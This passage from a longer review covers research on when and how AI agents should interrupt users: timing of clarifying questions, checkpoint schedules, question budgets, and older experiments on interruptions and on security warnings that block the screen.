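In the tool-use tasks, agents that learned the goal at the 10% mark did almost as well as those that had it from the start, but by 30% most of the benefit was gone. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so "10%" meant the first or second action. Gulati and colleagues attribute this decline to commitment, the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing fact. For example, every step may be wasted if the agent doesn't know which city the user is travelling to, whereas only the last step is affected if it doesn't know which card to charge.

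Two of the paper's claims go beyond what its figures support. The first is that answers about inputs keep their value until about halfway through a task. In the tool-use tasks, agents that got the answer at that point succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 33% for agents that never got it. The second is that an answer of any type after the midpoint does more harm than no answer. In code repair, even answers given 90% of the way through were better than none. A third set of tasks, simulating office work, didn't settle the matter because agents rarely succeeded even with complete instructions. The experiment supports asking about the goal at the very start, at least in short tasks, but doesn't establish a general deadline for other questions.

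A question also disrupts the user least at the start of a task, because someone who has just typed an instruction is usually still looking at the agent. In Kahlon's dataset, though, only a fifth of the necessary messages came before the agent's first action. The rest came during the task, when the user might well have turned to something else.

The simulated user in this experiment always knows the right answer and isn't disrupted by being asked. With a real user, the delay matters a great deal. If an agent sends a question about the goal as a notification and keeps working, an answer ten minutes later may arrive too late to help. The agent could instead stop and wait, or work only on parts of the task that don't depend on the answer.

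Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide whether and when to ask, running each through 100 sessions of the office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have since replaced all three. Claude completed 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 only 3%, so asking more often didn't go with more success, but the models differ in too many ways to conclude much about the effect of their questions.

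### Checkpoints in long tasks

Sometimes an agent doesn't know it has made a mistake. It may pick Friday when the user said Thursday, and carry on to the payment page. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) worked out how often an agent should pause during a long task so that the user can confirm the work so far.

They first watched eight people supervise three existing agents, on five tasks each. One common error was much like the Friday ticket: the agent's log recorded a click on 4 July while the screenshot showed 9 July. Seven of the eight disliked having to check only at the end. In most of the 40 trials, people followed the same cycle:

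1. **Confirm:** the user compares the latest screen with what they expected.
2. **Diagnose:** if something is wrong, the user goes back through the steps to find the first mistake.
3. **Correct:** the user tells the agent what it should have done.
4. **Redo:** the user waits while the agent repeats the work from that step.

The model assigns a time to each part of the cycle and a probability of success to each step of the task. Every checkpoint adds a confirmation, but it also limits how far back the user has to search and how much the agent has to repeat. The expected time with a given next checkpoint has three parts:

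- the time to confirm at that checkpoint;
- if every step since the last check was right, the expected time to finish from there, multiplied by the probability of that happening;
- for each step that could be the first mistake, the time to diagnose, correct, redo and finish, multiplied by the probability that the first mistake falls there.

A computer can find the best checkpoint schedule by working backwards from the end of the task and recording, for each starting point, the next checkpoint that leads to the fastest finish. Checkpoints are closer together around steps that often fail and farther apart where confirming takes longer. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, a ten-step task succeeds only about 35% of the time, so frequent checks are worthwhile.

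Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people from a university community. Each participant supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart in 8 steps, edited an image in 12 and played the cooking game Overcooked in 16. They did each kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The agent made its mistake at the same point both times, and the researchers varied the order of the conditions. Each participant also did one trial in which the agent made no mistake.

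| Task | Check at the end | With checkpoints | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 273 seconds | 225 seconds | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 233 seconds | 216 seconds | 7.5% |
| Overcooked | 314 seconds | 265 seconds | 15.6% |
| All tasks | 265 seconds | 229 seconds | 13.5% |

Checkpoints mainly helped when the agent went wrong near the beginning, cutting the time by about 29%. They cut it by about 2% for mistakes in the middle and increased it by 4.5% for late ones. Participants spent more time confirming in total, but each confirmation took 38% less time because there were fewer steps to consider. They also spent 17% less time on diagnosis and 22% less on redoing work.

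Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the checkpoints, seven preferred a single check at the end, and two had no preference. Most agreed that the checkpoints helped prevent harmful errors (83%), reduced errors overall (81%), saved time (71%) and made the task less of a mental burden (63%). Most also disagreed that the checkpoints disrupted their flow (77%).

That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the participants' only job was to watch the agent. Someone writing a report might have felt very differently about the same pauses. Likewise, the model includes the seconds a user spends confirming, but not the time they need to get back to other work.

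The 13.5% is also probably too high for ordinary use. Every pair of trials in the comparison included a mistake, but by the researchers' accuracy figures about a third of runs would have none, and checkpoints can only add time to those runs. The agent's working time made up 78% of the total, but participants presumably didn't sit through all of it, since sessions lasted about 15 minutes and seven tasks of about four minutes each would take about 28.

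The accuracy figures are also out of date. Zhou and colleagues based them on agents that completed only about 30% of multi-step benchmark tasks, and current agents are much more reliable. In the researchers' simulations of a 16-step task, the best schedule put a checkpoint at nearly every step when accuracy was 70% or lower, but only one, at the end, when accuracy was 99%. So as agents improve, saving time becomes a poor reason to stop and ask the user.

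Preventing harm is a better reason to ask, but the model measures costs only in time, so it can't distinguish a wrong item in a shopping cart from a deleted folder. The researchers suggest adding mandatory checkpoints before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. The model also assumes that a user who looks at a wrong result will recognise it and find the cause. In the researchers' first study, people failed to identify the mistake in five of the 40 trials.

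### Limiting the number of questions

Another approach is to cap the number of optional questions an agent can ask per task. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) called this cap an "interruption budget" in *Ask Less, Ask Better* and measured how much worse agents did under it. The cap excludes confirmations that the service's rules require, so it wouldn't stop an agent from asking permission to pay.

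They also wanted to distinguish good questions from bad ones. Each question costs 1 unit of attention, plus up to 1 for being hard to read and up to 1 for being avoidable, for example because the answer is on the web page or the user has already given it. The aim is to maximise

*R* − *λA*

where *R* is the agent's score on the task, *A* is the total attention cost, and *λ* is how much of the score the user would give up to save one unit of attention. A language model rated the questions. To check the ratings, two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions, and in 75% of the judgments that weren't ties they found the one with the higher attention cost more tiring.

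Eight models worked on retail, airline, telecom and product-search tasks, while another model played a customer who revealed preferences only when asked. Limiting the models to one question cut the attention cost by 73% and the average score by 7.1 points out of 100. A limit of two questions cut them by 52% and 4.0 points, and a limit of three by 36% and 2.8 points.

Zhang and colleagues report that agents with a limited question budget kept 86–94% of the score, but the agents earned much of that score without asking anything. Budgets of one, two and three questions kept 49%, 71% and 80% of the improvement that came from asking. On their figures, a three-question budget suits people who would give up more than about two points to avoid one unit of attention cost, and unlimited questions suit everyone else.

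Telling agents to ask sparingly worked much less well than a cap, and reduced the demand on users' attention by only 16%. The danger of a cap is that an agent that has used up its questions has to rely on its own judgment, however much the next question matters. In the train example, an agent that has used its one question to ask about the seat would have to guess whether the user can take the later train.

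The best results came from adding a second check, in which the model compared each proposed question with a record of what the user had already said. At the same budget, this reduced the demand on the user's attention by about another 13%, with little loss in score. Without the record, the check lowered both the score and the quality of the questions for a given demand on attention.

The researchers also tried a rule close to Horvitz's. The model listed possible interpretations of the request, gave each a probability, and asked a question only if it expected the answer to make one interpretation sufficiently more certain. In its original form, the rule didn't reduce the demand on attention at all. Among the questions the rule approved, the model's estimates of their value didn't correlate with the ratings. In a follow-up with three GPT models under the same budget, agents that used the rule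 scored 4.6 points lower than agents with only a cap, at equal demand on attention. This was only one version of the rule, but the result suggests that agents still find it harder to estimate the probabilities than to do the arithmetic.

Some newer models nevertheless ask far better questions than older ones. On the telecom tasks without a cap, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and scored 5.5 points higher than when it didn't ask, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher. But agents still often fail to ask useful questions. In the product searches, agents without a cap learned only 31% of what the customer had left unsaid.

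The simulated customers reply to every question, and an interruption burdens them equally whenever it comes. The results also depend on how much the customers disclose. For GPT-6-Astra with a budget of one, the second check raised the score by 11.7 points when customers disclosed only what it asked about, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed the tests' original instructions. A cap chosen for terse users might therefore be wrong for users who volunteer more.

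### Several agents and one person

When several agents work for one person, each question also delays the others. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model a person who is only sometimes available and can answer one question per period. Each agent lacks one fact. In each period, it can search existing records for that fact, work on parts of its task that don't need it, or wait. It can do any of these while a question is pending. The objective is to minimise the expected sum of four penalties: one for each task's delay, weighted by urgency; one for each search; one for each question sent, because it interrupts the person; and one for each answer, because it takes the person's time.

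One result is that an agent with other work to do should often ask sooner. If it asks straight away, it can do that work while it waits for the answer, whereas searching for the answer first would delay the work. In one numerical example, the person had to answer with 50% probability under the best policy, and adding one unit of independent work raised this to 75%.

Letting agents withdraw questions can also make a human answer more likely. Suppose the train agent asks whether the user has to be in London by ten, keeps looking through the calendar, finds a meeting at 10:30 and cancels the question. Because the agent can still find the answer itself after asking, it loses less by asking early. In another example, withdrawal reduced the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55 but again raised the probability of a human answer, from 50% to 75%. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor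 measure of how well it uses someone's attention.

Wang and colleagues also prove that no fixed ranking of individual questions is always best. In their example, task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer by searching. Task B is less urgent, and its agent will probably need the person. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a third task that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first while A's agent searches, because a successful search leaves the person free for the third task. An inbox that sorts questions by urgency alone would wrongly put A before B in this second case.

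Finding the exact best policy takes too much computation when there are more than a few tasks, so the researchers solve the problem for each task and each pair of tasks, and use the results to estimate how much the tasks delay one another. For example, if the person is available half the time and two agents can do nothing until they get answers, the one that goes second waits two extra periods on average. The policy multiplies that wait by the urgency of the less urgent task to calculate the loss from sharing the person.

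In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, this policy's loss was on average 0.07% higher than that of the best possible policy. It was 18% lower than for always asking and 29% lower than for searching once and then asking. It was only 1.1% lower than for a policy that planned each task well but ignored that the tasks competed for the same person, a difference that someone with three agents would probably not notice. With 48 tasks, that difference grew to about 12%.

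In a smaller test, real language-model agents chose suppliers for a scripted manager. Taking the competition into account saved 11% when the manager was available a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, but 2.5% or less in the other three settings. The figures vary widely because each setting had only ten sets of tasks.

In this model, the person always answers correctly, and a question carries the same penalty whether it arrives in the middle of a sentence or between two tasks. The person's availability in one period doesn't affect their availability in the next. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people often check in for a while and answer several questions together, in which case agents should have their questions ready when the person checks in.

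## Experiments on interrupting people at work

Researchers have deliberately interrupted people to find out how much harm an interruption does and how much its timing matters. Most of these experiments date from 1999 to 2014 and involve no AI. The interruptions are news headlines, puzzles and questions from a pretend boss. The experiments' age probably matters less than it would for a study of software, since they mainly measure memory, attention and mood.

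### Choosing the moment

*If Not Now, When?*, by Adamczyk and Bailey, tested whether the timing of an interruption matters. To identify good moments to interrupt, they first showed 25 people recordings of three computer tasks and asked them to mark where one step ended and the next began. The viewers agreed on 60–80% of the breakpoints. Adamczyk and Bailey predicted that an interruption would do the least harm at breakpoints that most viewers had marked, and the most harm during a step that viewers had divided up in different ways.

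Sixteen students then corrected a short document in Word, watched a news or documentary clip and summarised it, and searched university web pages for a publication. They did each kind of task four times, once without interruption. In the other three rounds, a window filled the screen with the first paragraph of a news story, and the student had to choose a headline for it before going on. An experimenter watched a copy of the student's screen and sent the window at the predicted best moment, at the predicted worst moment or at random. In the editing task, the predicted best moment was just after a correction, and the predicted worst was while the student was typing or selecting text.

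Students rated their annoyance 56% higher when the window came at the worst moment than at the best, their frustration 49% higher and the time pressure 55% higher. Annoyance was therefore 36% lower at the best moment than at the worst, not the 56% given in the paper's introduction. Students rated the program 43% more respectful of their work when the window came at the best moment. Timing had no significant effect on how long the tasks took or how quickly students returned to them, but the logs were accurate only to the second and could have missed small differences.

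Designers need to know how much better the best moment to interrupt is than a random one, since nobody would choose the worst moment on purpose. Annoyance was 43% higher at random moments than at the best ones, but with only 16 students this difference wasn't statistically significant. Time pressure was the only rating that was clearly better at the best moments. Waiting for a breakpoint probably helps, but the experiment doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much.

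The results are also among the more favorable for foreground takeovers. Every alert filled the screen to make sure nobody missed it, yet a takeover at the best moment didn't annoy students significantly more than no interruption at all. The sample is too small to prove that it did no harm, but a full-screen request doesn't necessarily infuriate people.

Takeovers caused obvious trouble when they covered something that kept going. During the video clip, the window hid the picture while the narration continued, and many students turned the sound down until they had answered. A payment dialog would cause the same problem for someone on a video call, but not for someone writing a paragraph, which stays as it was until they return.

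Bailey and Konstan (2006) compared alerts that arrived during a task with alerts that arrived between tasks. The tasks included adding, counting and reading comprehension, and the alerts asked people to read headlines or reason about the stock market. People made fewer errors and felt less anxious when the alerts came between tasks, as Jeuris, Tell and colleagues (2018) summarize the study in *The Hidden Cost of Window Management*. In *A Method, System, and Tools for Intelligent Interruption Management*, Adamczyk, Iqbal and Bailey (2005) also concluded from earlier experiments that delaying an alert until a better moment reduces its effects on speed, errors and mood.

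Some researchers have found interruptions harmful and others beneficial. *Examining the Effects of Interruptions at Different Breakpoints and Frequencies* (Powers, 2019) attributes part of this conflict to differences in the interruptions' timing.

An agent would also have to find the breakpoints by itself. Adamczyk and Bailey needed 25 viewers to map three short tasks and a person to spot the right moments live. They point out that software would need to be given such maps or learn them. An agent could probably recognise a few obvious breakpoints, such as sending an email or closing a document, but it would struggle to tell whether a writer who has stopped typing has finished a thought.

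### Getting back to work

A notification lets the user finish a sentence before looking at it. *Preparing to resume an interrupted task* (Trafton, Altmann and colleagues, 2003) cites research in which office workers tended to reach a logical stopping point before dealing with an interruption. The paper's own experiment tested whether a few seconds' warning before an interruption helps people resume their work afterwards.

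Seventeen employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory planned attacks by simulated tanks. They chose targets, fuel and munitions in several windows until another task replaced the whole display. Eight saw a flashing alert eight seconds before the switch, and the other nine got no warning. Everyone thought aloud, so the researchers could hear whether they were preparing to return to the planning task. The people who were warned prepared more and resumed planning faster. Those who weren't warned got faster at resuming with practice, so people can partly adapt even to abrupt interruptions.

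Trafton and colleagues explain the benefit with a model of memory. An intention such as "finish the sentence about costs" has a level of activation, which determines whether it comes to mind when the person returns:

activation = ln(*n* / √*T*)

Here *n* is the number of times the person has thought of the intention, and *T* is the time since they formed it. Suppose a writer repeats the intention five times in the two seconds before an agent's question takes over the screen. Its activation is then about 1.3, and falls to about −0.1 after another 30 seconds. If the writer had thought of it only once, its activation would by then be about −1.7. Because of the square root, an intention needs only twice as many repetitions to stay equally active for four times as long.

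The researchers estimated from an earlier puzzle experiment that fixing a goal in memory takes a second or two. An agent could therefore help by briefly showing "I'll need a decision about your train" before taking over the screen, although the later experiment tested only an eight-second warning.

On-screen reminders also raise activation, and Trafton and colleagues deliberately removed some of them. When the planning task resumed, the software had moved the pointer to a corner and deactivated every window, so participants couldn't use either to find their place. A word processor leaves the cursor in the unfinished sentence, so a warning may matter less to someone writing a report. An agent that takes over the screen should therefore restore the windows and cursor to exactly where they were.

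The request itself also affects how quickly people return to their work. *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) reports three experiments in which people took longer to resume a task after longer and more demanding interruptions. The interruptions lasted up to a minute, about as long as a user might take to compare two trains. A clear question with two buttons should therefore delay people less than a page of itineraries, however the agent presents it.

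Altmann and colleagues found that interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds, about as long as one step of the task, made people lose their place twice as often, and 4.4-second interruptions made them do so three times as often. Other kinds of error didn't increase, which suggests that people were still paying attention and had only lost track of which step came next.

Losing track of a step after an interruption can have serious consequences. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) describes a Northwest Airlines crew in Detroit who stopped their checklist to listen to an air traffic controller. They never returned to it, took off with the flaps in the wrong position, and crashed.

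The time lost is usually small by comparison. The resumption lag that Altmann and Trafton measured was only 1.9 seconds longer than the normal gap between actions. The invented example comparing a takeover with a notification assumed that the takeover took two extra minutes of attention. If it took only ten extra seconds and nothing else changed, the takeover would be better whatever the stakes, because the notification's delay was as bad as losing a minute. Lost time is therefore a weak argument against takeovers, and errors and stress are better ones.

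Laboratory figures may understate how long switching takes, however. Jeuris and colleagues point out that experiments usually let people move between simple full-screen tasks by pressing a button, while office workers often have to find several windows again. They asked seven people to switch between four tasks, each needing two to four windows, on a Windows 7 laptop. Each person made 12 switches in 50 minutes. After leaving out one participant who had misunderstood the tasks, they concluded that the switching itself took a lot of time. A dialog that disappears after one click should therefore delay the user less than a request that sends them into a browser, a banking app and back. Jeuris and colleagues also cite evidence that people who resume slowly make fewer errors, so a short resumption lag isn't always a good sign.

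### Faster work and more stress

People can sometimes make up the time they lose to interruptions. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke asked 48 people, mostly German university students, to play a personnel manager just back from holiday and answer three sets of 12 emails using a fact sheet. During two of the sets, a "supervisor" in another room phoned or sent an instant message about every two minutes, and the participant had to respond at once. The supervisor's questions were about personnel in one of these sets, such as how many employees were in the department that day, and about unrelated matters in the other, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party of 240.

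| Average result | No interruptions | Personnel questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on emails (minutes) | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Errors | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Stress (1–20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1–20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Effort (1–20) | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

People spent about 10% less time on the emails when the supervisor kept interrupting. This excludes time spent dealing with the supervisor, so they may not have finished any earlier. They also wrote slightly shorter emails, which may account for part of the difference. Mark and colleagues suggest that people who expect interruptions work faster to make up for the time they will lose.

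Interruptions raised stress by about a third, and also increased frustration, effort and time pressure, after only about 20 minutes. The researchers couldn't say whether people would get used to this over a working day or the strain would keep building. If agents' questions have the same effect, a company that looks only at how much work its staff finish would miss it.

Mark and colleagues found no extra errors, but they counted spelling mistakes, typing errors and polite phrases, none of which would reveal a badly reasoned answer. Researchers at George Mason University found that interruptions also lowered the overall quality of people's work, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Even Small Distractions Derail Productivity*. Answering routine emails from a fact sheet may leave less room for quality to fall than writing a report does.

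### Who controls the switch

Mark's participants had to respond at once, as people must when a request takes over the screen. McFarlane tested the effect of giving people more control by comparing immediate, negotiated, mediated and scheduled interruptions in one experiment.

McFarlane's 36 participants, half of them women, played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch diplomats jumping from an embassy. Each diplomat had to bounce three times, in three different places, to survive. During the game, players also received puzzles in which they had to match shapes by colour or by form. An open puzzle completely covered the game, which kept running underneath. Each round lasted four and a half minutes and had 59 diplomats and 80 puzzles. McFarlane told players that the two tasks were equally important, and everyone used all four methods after about an hour of practice.

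| Method | When puzzles appeared | Diplomats saved | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | As soon as they arrived | Fewer than with negotiation | Quickest answers, few left undone |
| Negotiated | When the player opened them, after a brief flash | Most | Late answers, more left undone |
| Mediated | When few diplomats were falling, or too many puzzles were waiting | About the same as immediate | Later than immediate, few left undone |
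| Scheduled | Every 25 seconds | Fewest | Late answers, more left undone |

Negotiation worked best for the game, but players put off the puzzles and left more of them unsolved when time ran out. *Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction* (McFarlane, 1999), a shorter account of the same experiment, says that they were only taking more time to "procrastinate making matching choices". Once they opened a puzzle, they solved it faster than with immediate or mediated interruption, and about as fast as with scheduled interruption.

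Players gave more wrong answers with immediate interruption than with any other method. But they also got through more puzzles than they did with negotiation, and the share of wrong answers didn't differ significantly between the two methods. The experiment shows that users' other work suffers less when they control the timing, but not that they give better answers than when a request takes over the screen.

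Immediate interruption also produced the most misdirected keystrokes. Players made 9,942 keying errors in all, and about 23% of these were game keys pressed while a puzzle was on the screen. They did no harm because the puzzles used different keys, but a user who made the same mistake in a payment dialog could buy a ticket by accident.

Scheduled interruption probably did so badly because the puzzles piled up. A new one arrived about every 3.4 seconds, so roughly seven were waiting at each switch, and players had to solve them all before they could see the game again. Saving up an agent's questions should do much less harm to someone writing a report, because the report doesn't change while they answer.

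The mediating software estimated how busy players were by counting the diplomats on the screen. It delayed puzzles while there were many diplomats, but never let more than six puzzles accumulate. Players saved no more diplomats than when puzzles interrupted them immediately, so this crude estimate of workload didn't improve their performance on the main task. Estimating how busy someone is from their typing could easily be just as crude.

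McFarlane recommends negotiation unless small delays matter, in which case immediate interruption is better. His results also support combining a notification with a takeover, an option the usual argument about takeovers overlooks. In all four conditions, an open puzzle covered the game. In the negotiated condition, a 0.15-second flash signalled that a puzzle was waiting, and players chose when to open it. The equivalent for an agent is a small notice that opens into a full-screen request when the user is ready.

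Not everyone wanted as much control as negotiation gave them. Negotiation was the first choice of 17 participants, while seven preferred mediation, six immediate interruption and five the schedule. Nine people ranked negotiation third or last. Players tended to do best on the game with the method they preferred, which is a good reason to let users choose. But the skills and experience they reported beforehand predicted almost nothing about their performance, so users may need to try the options before they can choose well.

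When negotiating, some players solved single puzzles during gaps in the game. Others waited for a quiet spell and then felt obliged to clear the whole queue, because each puzzle they solved revealed the next. A user who opens an inbox of agents' questions to answer one may likewise feel obliged to answer them all.

Postponing a question also has drawbacks. McFarlane cites a study of telephone interruptions in which people sometimes preferred to be interrupted immediately, because deciding when to take the interruption wasn't worth the trouble. The same may well be true of a question the user can answer with one tap. A waiting question can also stay on the user's mind. Jeuris and colleagues cite experiments in which people did worse on demanding tasks when they knew they had an unfinished task to return to, unless they had made a specific plan for it. A "Remind me at 3 pm" button might therefore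 be better than a persistent badge.

McFarlane designed the game to resemble work such as emergency dispatch and air traffic control, where events don't stop while the operator looks away. It also interrupted people far more often than a well-designed agent would. Both features probably made the differences between the methods larger than they would be in an office.

### The form of the alert

Researchers have tested the timing of interruptions much more thoroughly than their size on the screen. Adamczyk and Bailey used only full-screen windows, and McFarlane's puzzles always covered the game. Mark and colleagues compared phone calls with instant messages and found no significant difference in the time people took, the errors they made or the stress they reported.

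McFarlane cites an older study with a different result, in which people entering data found on-screen messages more disruptive than phone calls or visitors. This might be because an on-screen message competes with the work for the display and often the keyboard. If so, a question sent to the user's phone could be less disruptive than one on the computer they are writing on, though the phone has distractions of its own.

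Incoming calls are the most familiar foreground takeovers. *Interrupted by a phone call* (Böhmer, Lander and colleagues, 2014) argued that phones had become multipurpose computers but still announced calls in much the same way. According to the paper, the alert fills the screen and the user has to accept or decline the call, even when it matters less than what they were doing. The researchers explored less disruptive ways to announce calls.

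*Back to the App*, by Leiva, Böhmer and colleagues, studied the effect of such interruptions on everyday app use. It used logs from 3,611 Android users, collected between August 2010 and January 2012, that recorded the app in front twice a second. Calls interrupted only about 3% of daily app use. People normally used an app for 24.8 seconds at a time, but when a call interrupted them, they used it for 107.1 seconds in total, not counting the call. When they chose to switch to another app and back, the time rose from 18.9 to 87.9 seconds.

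Leiva and colleagues conclude that an interruption can make a task take up to four times as long, but the logs are not enough to show this. A call that arrives at a random moment is more likely to land in a long session than a short one. Suppose half of someone's sessions with an app last 10 seconds and half last 90, for an average of 50. A random call is nine times as likely to hit a long session, so the interrupted sessions would average 82 seconds even if the calls had no effect. Comparing each person's interrupted use of an app with the same person's normal use, as the researchers did, doesn't remove this bias. They acknowledge that the study was uncontrolled and that time spent in an app is only a rough measure of the time needed to finish a task.

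Their suggestions are still sensible, though the study didn't test them. A phone could signal a call half a second before showing it, or fade the alert in, so the user has time to register what they were doing. When the user returns, the phone could replay the last moments of activity in the app. An agent could do the same before and after a takeover.

McFarlane cites guidelines for US Navy command systems that recommend making more important alerts more noticeable and letting the operator decide when to deal with them. Sidekick's coloured window applies a similar idea to an agent's failures.

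### Questions that serve the user's goals

Almost all the alerts in these experiments were about things that participants had no reason to care about. They didn't need a headline for the news story, and the hot dogs were for an imaginary party. An agent's question about a £71 fare helps with a task that the user assigned, so people might find it less annoying than a headline quiz and more respectful of their time. They would also lose something by ignoring it. The experiments measured the harm done by interruptions, but almost none of the benefits of an agent's question.

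Relevance doesn't necessarily make an interruption less disruptive. Mark and her colleagues ran their experiment partly because office workers in an earlier field study had told her that interruptions related to their current work were helpful. In the experiment, questions on the same topic as the emails were just as stressful as unrelated questions about hot dogs. Mark and her colleagues also cite two experiments with conflicting results. Alerts that closely matched the task helped people in one, while similarity between the interruption and the task made things worse in the other.

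A question about a train serves one of the user's goals, but it isn't relevant in that sense to someone writing a report, because it has nothing to do with the paragraph on the screen. The unrelated alerts may therefore be a better guide to how much switching disrupts work than they first appear. A coding agent's question about the file its user is editing would be closer to Mark's personnel questions.

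Agents' questions can also be harder than the ones in the experiments, such as colour-matching puzzles, which contain everything a person needs to solve them. To choose between an 8:15 and a 9:45 departure, for example, a user has to remember what they asked for an hour ago and when their meeting in London starts. If Monk's results carry over, this extra thinking will delay the user's return to their work unless the agent includes the missing context in the question.

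An interruption may also worsen the user's answer. *Tasks Interrupted* reports that people who expect time pressure when they return to an interrupted task have "attention residue", meaning part of their mind stays on that task, and they perform worse on the one that interrupted them. A "ready-to-resume" plan for the unfinished work reduces the effect. A poor answer to a headline quiz does no harm, but for a payment, as for a security message that arrives mid-task, the quality of the decision matters more than the few seconds it takes to get back to work. A user whose report is due this afternoon is under this kind of pressure, and might choose a better train after first noting down how the next sentence was going to end.

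## Studies of warnings that block the screen

Of the prompts that researchers have studied for a long time, the warnings that browsers and operating systems show before something dangerous are the most similar to an agent's approval request. Both describe an action and ask the user to allow or refuse it. Researchers have tested warnings on people who thought the danger was real, which is rare in experiments on interruption. The main difference is that a phishing warning is nearly always right, so the user should leave the site, while an agent usually asks permission for something the user wants.

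### Blocking and passive warnings

*You've Been Warned* (Egelman, Cranor and Hong, 2008) provides some of the strongest evidence for stopping the user. Sixty people took part in what they were told was a study of online shopping. They used their own email accounts and credit cards to buy paper clips from Amazon and something cheap on eBay. After each purchase, the experimenter sent them a fake email with a link to a copy of the shop's login page. The Amazon email said the order would be cancelled unless the customer followed the link.

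| Warning on the fake page | Participants | Entered their login details |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: a dialog over a dimmed page | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer: a full-page block | 20 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer: a small pop-up | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 |

The pop-up worked no better than showing no warning. It could take five seconds to appear, and by then many people were typing, so their next keystroke dismissed it. Six of the ten missed it at least once this way. It also gave no advice, and the only option was to close it. A label that stays at the edge of the screen until the user answers has neither problem, so the result is stronger evidence against short-lived messages than against small ones.

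The blocking warning that covered the whole page did worse than the other one, so size doesn't explain the difference between them either. Half of the people who saw the full-page warning, in Internet Explorer, said they recognised it, compared with four of the 20 who saw the Firefox warning. Internet Explorer used a similar page for expired security certificates, a common and usually harmless problem. People who recognised a warning were less likely to read it and more likely to ignore it. One said it "looked like warnings I see at work which I know to ignore".

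Habits that people learn from a frequent warning can make a rare one less effective. Kirwan, Anderson and colleagues call this effect "generalization" in *Using fMRI to Measure Stimulus Generalization of Software Notification to Security Warnings*. An agent that uses the same dialog to ask about cookies and payments makes this effect more likely.

Two people in the full-page group never read the warning. They closed the window, clicked the link in the email again and repeated this four or five times before giving up. They were safe because closing the window counted as a refusal. Closing an agent's approval request should also count as a refusal.

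The groups were small and based on the browser participants already used, so Firefox users may have differed from the others in ways the researchers didn't measure. No participant saw the warnings more than a few times, so the results apply to rare requests.

### Drawing attention to the key fact

People don't necessarily read a dialog that stops them. For *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues paid people to review online games. The researchers secretly ran the third game's website, which showed what looked like a Windows dialog for approving a software installation. The publisher was listed as either Microsoft or "Miicr0s0ft", and 2,277 people reached the dialog.

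The researchers tried several ways of drawing attention to the publisher's name. The table shows four of the twelve designs. The last column shows how many people installed the impostor's software and couldn't pick out its name afterwards.

| Design | Installed from Microsoft | Installed from the impostor | Installed from the impostor unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dialog | 63% | 61% | 51% |
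| Name in yellow on black | 65% | 39% | 32% |
| Moving highlight and five-second wait | 60% | 31% | 15% |
| User has to type the name | 60% | 32% | 8% |

With the plain dialog, the publisher's name made almost no difference to what people did. The better designs roughly halved installations from the impostor and barely changed installations from Microsoft, so they helped people tell the two apart. An agent could use the same method and make the user type the day of travel before it buys a ticket. This would be tedious for a £4 bus fare, but it would probably catch a ticket for the wrong day.

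But attention didn't always lead to caution. Of the 96 people who had to type the impostor's name, 23 could identify it afterwards and had installed the software anyway. In pilot tests, people who did this often said their antivirus software would protect them.

Longer waits, by contrast, reduced approval of harmless requests as well as dangerous ones. In a second experiment, a game asked for access either to a website cookie or to every file on the computer. When the wait went from five seconds to ten, approval of the cookie request fell from 36% to 24%, and approval of the file request fell from 27% to 19%. The groups had fewer than 40 people each, so the figures are rough. They suggest that a long delay mostly makes people give up, which would leave an agent's task, such as buying a train ticket, unfinished.

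By the earlier calculation, a takeover is better than a notification only if people read it more carefully. These dialogs were all about the same size, yet the share of people who approved the impostor without realizing it ranged from 8% to 51%. What users have to do before approving may matter more than how much of the screen the request covers.

### Millions of real warnings

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed to people during ordinary browsing. It tested whether users ignore every warning, as security specialists used to say and laboratory studies seemed to confirm. Every warning filled the page, and users could override it. Some were certificate warnings, which appear when the browser can't confirm a site's identity.

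| Warning | Firefox users who continued | Chrome users who continued |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7% | 23% |
| Phishing | 9% | 18% |
| Certificate error | 33% | 70% |

Five of the six warnings stopped most people who saw them, contrary to the claim that users ignore them all. The laboratory studies probably made people look more careless than they are. In one, 53% of participants continued past a certificate warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own accounts did. In another, more than 40% said being in a laboratory had influenced them. Experiments in which people approve an agent's pretend purchases may have the same bias.

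Chrome's certificate warning did much worse than the rest, and Akhawe and Felt found several likely reasons. By default, Firefox permanently remembered that a user had accepted a site's faulty certificate, while Chrome asked again every time. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright when their certificates failed, which removed cases where users might have been careful. They estimate that this could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

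People may also have had good reason to continue. Warnings about malicious software are almost never false alarms, but many certificate errors come from a badly configured server. An agent's approval requests resemble certificate warnings because the sensible answer is usually yes. Users who learn this will approve requests quickly, including ones they should reject.

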